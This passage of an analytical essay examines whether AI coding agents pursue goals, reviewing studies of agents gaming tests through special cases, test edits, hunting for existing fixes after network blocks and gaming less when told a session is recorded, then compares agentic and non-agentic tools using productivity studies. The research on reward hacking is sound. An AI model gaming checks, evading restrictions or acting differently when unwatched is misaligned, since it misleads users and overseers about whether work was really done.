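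The treatment of these runs matters a great deal because few tasks are long enough to test a strong model. Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, games five and fails two. Fitting METR's curve to this result alone, with β set to 1, gives a 50% horizon of 16 × P/(1 − P) hours, where P is the success rate:

| Treatment of gamed runs | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
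|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% | 7 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 60% | 24 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 80% | 64 hours | Over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This could underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes measures how long a task the model can get a passing score on, though it may do very little of the work a person would have to do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

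### Searching for an existing answer

Some agents pass the tests with a correct repair that someone else wrote. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 issues in nine programming languages. The same models judged, by majority vote, whether an agent had tried to find the project's own later repair or reconstruct it from memory. Depending on the model, agents tried this in 61% to 90% of runs with network access. In 36% to 72% of runs, they found something useful and resolved the issue.

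The standard prompt didn't forbid any of this, and a human programmer might well look for an existing repair too. But a score that depends on finding one is poor evidence that the agent can plan or write the repair itself.

Ludwig and colleagues then cut off network access. The share of runs with an attempt barely changed, but the share in which the attempt helped fell from 44–79% to 24–34%. A single failed attempt to use the network also counts as an attempt, so the steady share of runs with an attempt doesn't show that agents switched to other routes when the network failed.

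*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) shows in more detail what agents do during a run. Gui gave agents 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including Linux, and ran each model three times per task. The agents could read the code and propose a fix, but Gui had removed the real fix and blocked the network. Nearly all of the eight models in the main comparison searched for the real fix anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They looked in the project's history and then elsewhere on the machine, moving on as each search failed. In one run, a DeepSeek model guessed that it was in a benchmark and tried several such searches before settling on its own fix. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran for comparison, made no attempts that Gui considered gaming.

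### A wrong goal or rewarded habits

These agents may be pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. An agent that tries one way after another to pass the tests wants to pass them in Soares's behaviourist sense, because it keeps working towards the same outcome despite obstacles. Such an agent would also fit his warning that a trained AI may pursue something other than what its developers intended.

Reinforcement learning may instead have rewarded whatever passed the tests, leaving the model with habits that it repeats in familiar situations. A model that had often earned rewards by adding special cases could keep adding them without comparing the consequences of its options. Gui favours this kind of explanation and calls the searches a "learned shortcut" from training tasks that leaked their answers. Different models used similar sequences of commands, which fits that account, but Gui didn't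 train any models to test it.

#### When the usual route is closed

If an agent is trying to pass the tests, blocking its usual method should make it look for others, including ones that training never rewarded. An agent that has only a few habits should have nothing else to try once those are blocked.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 looks more like the second case. It passed 43% of the contest problems with one altered test, always by using a special case. It passed none of the 90 problems with two contradictory tests, which a single special case can't satisfy, although it could have edited the tests. GPT-5, given a looser prompt, had passed 92% of problems of that type. Part of the difference may be because Ghosh allowed three submissions per run, while Zhong and colleagues allowed ten turns. Still, GPT-5 seems to have been much more flexible about how it passed.

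In OpenAI's training run, two methods of passing the tests without doing the task spread to nearly every task, as one would expect of a rewarded habit, but the model also found methods that exploited a weakness in one particular task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a July security evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

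In Ghosh's runs, 16 of 55 gamed solutions contained the special case in the first version the agent wrote, before it had run any tests. A longer series of failed tests didn't make gaming more likely. These results count against the idea that agents game only as a last resort. Gaming this early could involve a small amount of planning, if the agent had read the tests and predicted that an honest solution would fail, but it could also come from a habit of making code match the tests.

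A model with one general goal of scoring well should behave fairly consistently across tasks. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a model's rate of gaming in one setting didn't predict its rate in another. This favours explaining gaming by separate habits rather than one general goal, although some opportunities for gaming were harder to find than others.

#### More reasoning and more training

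Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested more directly whether gaming is instinctive or purposeful. More room to reason might lead a model to reconsider if gaming is instinctive, but should help it find opportunities if gaming is purposeful. They used eight settings, three of which involved coding or working at a command line. In one of the others, a customer service agent could improve its ratings by sending the feedback link less often to angry customers.

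All six models in the comparison gamed the tests more at high reasoning effort than at low, which is some evidence that the gaming is purposeful. But the effect was weak. The error bars overlapped for three of the models, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it, which would be odd if gaming depended on a written plan.

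Training had a larger effect. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning gamed between 32% and 170% more often than the original. The average increase across the pairs was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the rest. The larger increase in coding is consistent with models repeating what worked in training, since many of the rewarded tasks involved code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite a statement by Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes special cases at least partly because its training rewarded them.

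However, some earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, so they had fewer chances to game them. Training could also have taught the models a general goal instead of particular habits, and the increase alone doesn't show which they learned.

#### When instructions forbid gaming

If an agent had a goal of its own to pass the tests, a sentence in the prompt shouldn't remove it. In many cases, a sentence or two removed most of the gaming:

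| Source | Model and task | Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, contest problems with contradictory tests | Strict instead of loose instructions | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, SWE-bench with contradictory tests | Strict instead of loose instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, SWE-bench with contradictory tests | Option to hand the task to a person | 54% | 9% |
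| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5, contest problems with one altered test | "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" | 37% | 2% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Three open models, SWE-bench Multilingual | Instruction to work out the solution independently | 61–90% | 10–14% |

The loosest instructions for the contest problems told the agent to "pass all tests", so GPT-5 may have taken that as the user's main request. If so, its goal was the prompt-dependent kind, which Christiano distinguished from the dangerous kind.

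When GPT-5 had the option to hand over the task, it usually did, although an agent that aimed only to pass the tests would gain nothing by giving up. GPT-5 seems to have been looking for an acceptable way to finish, and gamed the tests when it thought it had no other. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Some gaming persists even when instructions forbid it. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks when instructed to stop and explain. On the contest problems, o3's gaming rate was still 33% under the strict instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that forbidding the specific trick in each setting reduced gaming for nearly every model but did not eliminate it. A tendency that persists after the user has explicitly forbidden it is more like a goal of the AI's own, but also more like an ingrained habit.

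Ghosh found that adding the sentence "This session is recorded" reduced Sonnet 5.5's gamed solutions from 22 of 60 to 6, although the sentence doesn't forbid anything. The model may have expected someone to object, or the sentence may just have made it more careful. It didn't game the tests more often when Ghosh also offered it a tool described as unrecorded, which is some evidence that it had no strategy of gaming them whenever nobody was watching.

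On these problems, Sonnet 5.5 mostly behaved as if gaming the tests were a habit that an instruction could switch off. GPT-5 and o3 found more varied ways to pass the tests, so "goal-directed" describes them better, although what GPT-5 aimed for depended heavily on the prompt. None of the experiments shows that a model compared the longer-term consequences of its options. A clearer test would train a model on tasks where only one method of gaming earns a reward, then block that method and check whether the model finds others it has never used.

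### Why gaming doesn't show that goals are necessary

If some of these models do pursue passing tests as a goal, they acquired it in training, where their developers rewarded success at software tasks. That doesn't show that they needed the goal to succeed. The goal could be what Carlsmith calls a byproduct of sophistication.

Agents can do well without gaming the tests. Sonnet 5.5 solved 28 of 30 ordinary problems under Ghosh's rule against special cases, compared with 29 without it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, forbidding agents to look for existing repairs lowered their success rates from 81–90% to 73–77%. But when the agents had no network access, the same instruction barely changed one model's success rate and raised the other two models' rates by about two points. Most of the lost successes therefore probably came from repairs found online.

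However, these results don't show that goal pursuit is unnecessary. An agent that follows the instruction still runs tests, recovers from errors and keeps working towards a correct program, so the instruction may have replaced a wrong goal with the right one. Testing whether the job needs a goal at all would require comparing the agent with something that doesn't keep working towards a target, such as a fixed pipeline.

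A program that appears to game its tests doesn't prove that the system had a goal either. A filter like AlphaCode's would accept a program that happened to contain a list of the expected answers, even though the model had seen no test results. Training that rewards passing patches could also teach a pipeline model to write special cases for the tests, even though the model never chooses its own next step.

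## Whether non-agentic coding tools can compete with agents

Even if people can build complex software without an AI that pursues goals, they may stop doing so if agents finish it sooner or more cheaply. Two equally skilled programmers might each add support for dollars to the mug shop, one using a completion tool and a chat assistant but deciding every step and running every command, while the other gives the job to a coding agent and checks the result. A fair comparison would count the time until the shop works, wages, AI charges, and the faults that customers find later.

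### Automation as a set of services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a detailed case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI can automate most work without a general agent in charge. He describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Each service performs a task with limited time, scope and resources. A system built for such a task has little reason to gather extra resources or pursue long-term aims, because both would be wasteful. Many services coordinated together could do a very broad range of work, including developing new services, without the whole system having a goal of its own.

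For the shop, one service might turn the owner's request into a specification, another might find every stored price, and others might edit and test the code. Drexler thinks people can guide and monitor fast automated work without approving each step. Some of the services could also be agents with narrow tasks. A coding agent that adds dollars and then stops would fit this model fairly well, so Drexler is mainly arguing against the need for one agent with broad, lasting goals.

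Drexler returned to the report after GPT-4 came out. He had expected specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. He found some support for his view in the fact that language models had learned a great deal by predicting text, without acting or pursuing goals. But he conceded that they had significantly weakened his argument that one general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He still saw no compelling value in general agents, but thought people would probably build them.

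Another writer used invented numbers to illustrate the economics of this change. Suppose training a separate system for each task costs $1 trillion per system, while training one general model costs $999 billion and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. Ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion with separate systems and about $1 trillion with the general model. Turning the general model into an agent could be one more cheap adaptation, so a company that sells non-agentic tools could easily sell agents too.

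### Human delay and the choice of experiments

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools, partly because people slow tools down. If a person's decisions take half the time in a trading system, making the software infinitely fast only doubles the system's speed. As the AI improves, the person causes a larger share of the delay, so customers may prefer an agent even if it is worse in some other ways.

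He adds that people who approve an AI's choices all day lose the skill to correct those choices. In a form of chess where people played with computer help, he writes, games after about 2007 were increasingly decided by the human partner's mistakes. But the rules of chess define winning, while the shop's owner still has to tell someone which exchange rate a refund should use.

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns and computes better if it can choose its own actions, such as which data to examine, how long to work on a question and when to use other software. He also argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. This assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, which isn't always true. In one case, a short agent loop made a model worse at writing single methods.

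In everyday programming, the second argument partly reduces to the first. A chat assistant could suggest a good test order for finding the shop's invoice bug, but the programmer would have to place the order and paste the result into the chat. If finding a bug takes 20 one-minute experiments, and using the chat assistant adds five minutes of the programmer's time to each, the agent needs 20 minutes and the programmer with the chat assistant needs two hours to get the same information. The second argument adds more to the first in training, where a model that acts can learn from the consequences of its own mistakes.

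The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that tools and agents will specialise. He accepted that people will build useful agents, and he didn't claim that tools could provide the same economic benefits. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, which takes far more training steps than a system could complete if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He compared the resulting model to a forklift with a light adapter on top that turns it into a chatbot or an agent, and estimated that 99.9% of the computation went into the forklift.

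Barak was describing models such as GPT-3.5, and developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning for models such as o3. Even if his estimate still held, it would be evidence about where the ability comes from, not about which product customers will buy. If the adapter takes so little to add, developers have little reason to leave it off. A critic of Barak similarly argued that these models are very easy to turn into agents and that competition pushes developers to do so.

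### The first trials of AI coding tools

The first well-known experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), tested GitHub Copilot, then a completion tool that suggested code as the programmer typed. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%). Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot.

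The participants received a full description of the task, along with twelve tests they could run as often as they liked. They didn't have to find out what a customer wanted or fit their code into an existing system. Later field experiments, which Demirer, Musolff and Yang cite in their 2026 study of AI coding tools, found a smaller gain of about 26% from completion tools.

The next trial to attract wide attention had the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

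METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mostly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that might take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

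These trials compare AI with no AI, so they don't show whether agents are better than other tools. It's also unclear which kind of tool the 2025 trial tested, because the developers mainly used Cursor, which Demirer and colleagues count as agentic but another study groups with completion and chat tools.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether non-agentic tools can compete with agents. In April and May 2025, 20 students worked for 40 minutes with Copilot's completion and chat, and for 40 minutes with the agent OpenHands. The tasks included fixing bugs and adding features in large existing projects, and the researchers chose ones that agents had failed to solve alone. With the agent, the students' task correctness was 35% higher and they spent about half as much of their own time. Much of the time saved came from letting the agent debug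 and set up the software.

Both tools used models of similar quality, so the difference probably comes largely from the agent's ability to act. The students used Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent, which should have favoured Copilot. But the sample was small, the sessions were short, and three of the four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. Participants also reported trouble understanding what the agent had done.

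Chat may also be more useful than code completion for some work. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study of Copilot, found that developers completed more tasks when they used only chat than when they didn't use Copilot. Code suggestions, alone or combined with chat, had no significant effect on the number of tasks they completed.

### From lines of code to releases

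*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, examines each kind of tool separately. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compares how the two developers' output changed.

They distinguish completion tools, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. These were the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

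| Measure | Completion | Supervised agents | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

A release is a version of the software that developers publish for others to use. The figures in each row add up to an increase of about 180% in commits from all three kinds of tool, but only 30% in releases. Adopting agents seems to add about 20% to the number of releases, far less than the increase in code suggests. This figure varies by product, from 29% for Claude Code to close to zero for Copilot's supervised agent and Codex, although the last two estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain.

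Developers may adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which would make the agent look more useful than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues also studied developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Those developers' commits settled about 23% above their earlier level, so busy periods might explain part of the increase after adopting agents, but not most of it.

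People who adopted completion tools were more active on average than those who adopted agents, but among the most active quarter of each group, commits still rose more with supervised agents (62%) than with completion (21%). It is harder to separate the effect of the agents' greater freedom to act from that of their much better models, because the completion data are from 2022 and the agent data from 2025. A completion or chat tool with a 2025 model might have closed some of the gap.

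More software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. People may not want the additional apps, or may not have found them yet.

### The work around the coding

Releases increase less than code partly because someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and combine them with the rest of the system. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 for writing code and 60 for everything else. Even if coding became instant, the project would still take 60 hours, so faster coding can make it at most 1.67 times as fast. In general, if coding is a fraction c of the work and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − c) + c/s) times as fast.

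| Effect of the tool | Coding | Other work | Project speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 hours | 60 hours | 1.00 |
| Coding twice as fast | 20 hours | 60 hours | 1.25 |
| Coding instant | 0 hours | 60 hours | 1.67 |
| Coding instant, other work up by half | 0 hours | 90 hours | 1.11 |
| Coding instant, other work halved | 0 hours | 30 hours | 3.33 |

A programmer whose completion tool halves the coding time is therefore only a third slower than one with an instant agent. If the agent's code takes much longer to review, the programmer with the completion tool finishes first. The agent has a large advantage only if it also takes over some of the other work, such as running tests or finding out why a change breaks the sales report.

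Demirer and colleagues model the same bottleneck with a formula in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. With the values that best fit the completion data, multiplying one stage's output by A multiplies the next stage's output by (0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3). Completion tools multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula gives 1.54 times as many edited files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Under this formula, no increase in code can multiply the next stage's output by more than 1.59.

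The team chose the values to fit these data, so the close match is not independent evidence. But with the same values, the formula predicts far too few files, commits and pull requests for supervised agents. The team's explanation is that agents also help at later stages, while a completion tool helps only with writing code. An agent that can prepare a whole pull request lets a programmer skip several stages of work that they would have to do with a completion tool.

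### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company through this change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for Cursor and later Claude Code without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

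The average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. That increase includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave multiples of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

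The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests weren't just the same work split into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features also increased more than routine maintenance did. Adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect could have been due to chance. An agent may therefore give a new company a much larger advantage than it gives a bank with decades of old code.

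Cost matters less than it might seem. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. If an hour of a developer's time costs $100, the tool pays for itself at the higher figure by saving about nine hours a month. This estimate leaves out the time colleagues spend on reviews.

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. In the mug shop, for example, a programmer might fix the wrong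 refund with a new change instead of reversing the old one.

Other data suggest that people review a smaller share of code as AI writes more of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that the share of changes with a human review tended to fall as signs of AI automation increased. Pull requests with signs of AI use had a lower review rate than others, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment.

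The company's experience also shows that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of speed. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, yet the preferred estimate of the speed gain was only 1.46 times. AI laboratories' figures for their own code deserve further caution because the laboratories report the figures themselves and sell the tools.

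### Building the software and keeping pace

People with non-agentic tools can build complex software. Programmers wrote operating systems, browsers and payment systems before language models existed, and programmers with a completion tool can still use the same methods. Because the programmer does the planning, this is very little evidence of what the AI could do alone. Some AI systems can also do part of the job without choosing their own next step, as Agentless did with bug reports.

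The evidence is less favourable on whether a firm that uses only non-agentic tools would keep pace with firms that use agents. An agent can search the files, run the tests and try another repair while its user does something else. A firm that allows agents also has more options than one that forbids them, because it can still use completion or chat wherever these work better. This is a more convincing form of Gwern's claim that an agent can do anything a tool can, because the firm doesn't need the agent to recognise when it shouldn't act.

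Firms that forbid agents may be at only a modest disadvantage for now. In the GitHub data, agents increased releases by about 20%, and better models could account for some of that. A firm could accept such a gap if its customers care more about reliability than new features, or if most of its work is agreeing on requirements and checking changes to old code. A payment company, for example, could lose more money from a single serious fault than it would earn from a year of faster releases.

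The gap would grow if agents became reliable enough to take over more of the specifying, reviewing and integrating. The Bun port could go ahead without full human review partly because it had a working original and a large test suite. A firm without either would also save time by removing human review, but it would have much less evidence that its software works.

A randomised trial could measure the gap directly. Teams would build and maintain similar products for six months with the same model, half with only completion and chat and half with agents as well. The researchers would count every hour of human work, including specification and review, and keep recording faults after release. None of these studies ran such a trial, so they can't separate the value of an agent's freedom to act from the value of a better model over a six-month project.
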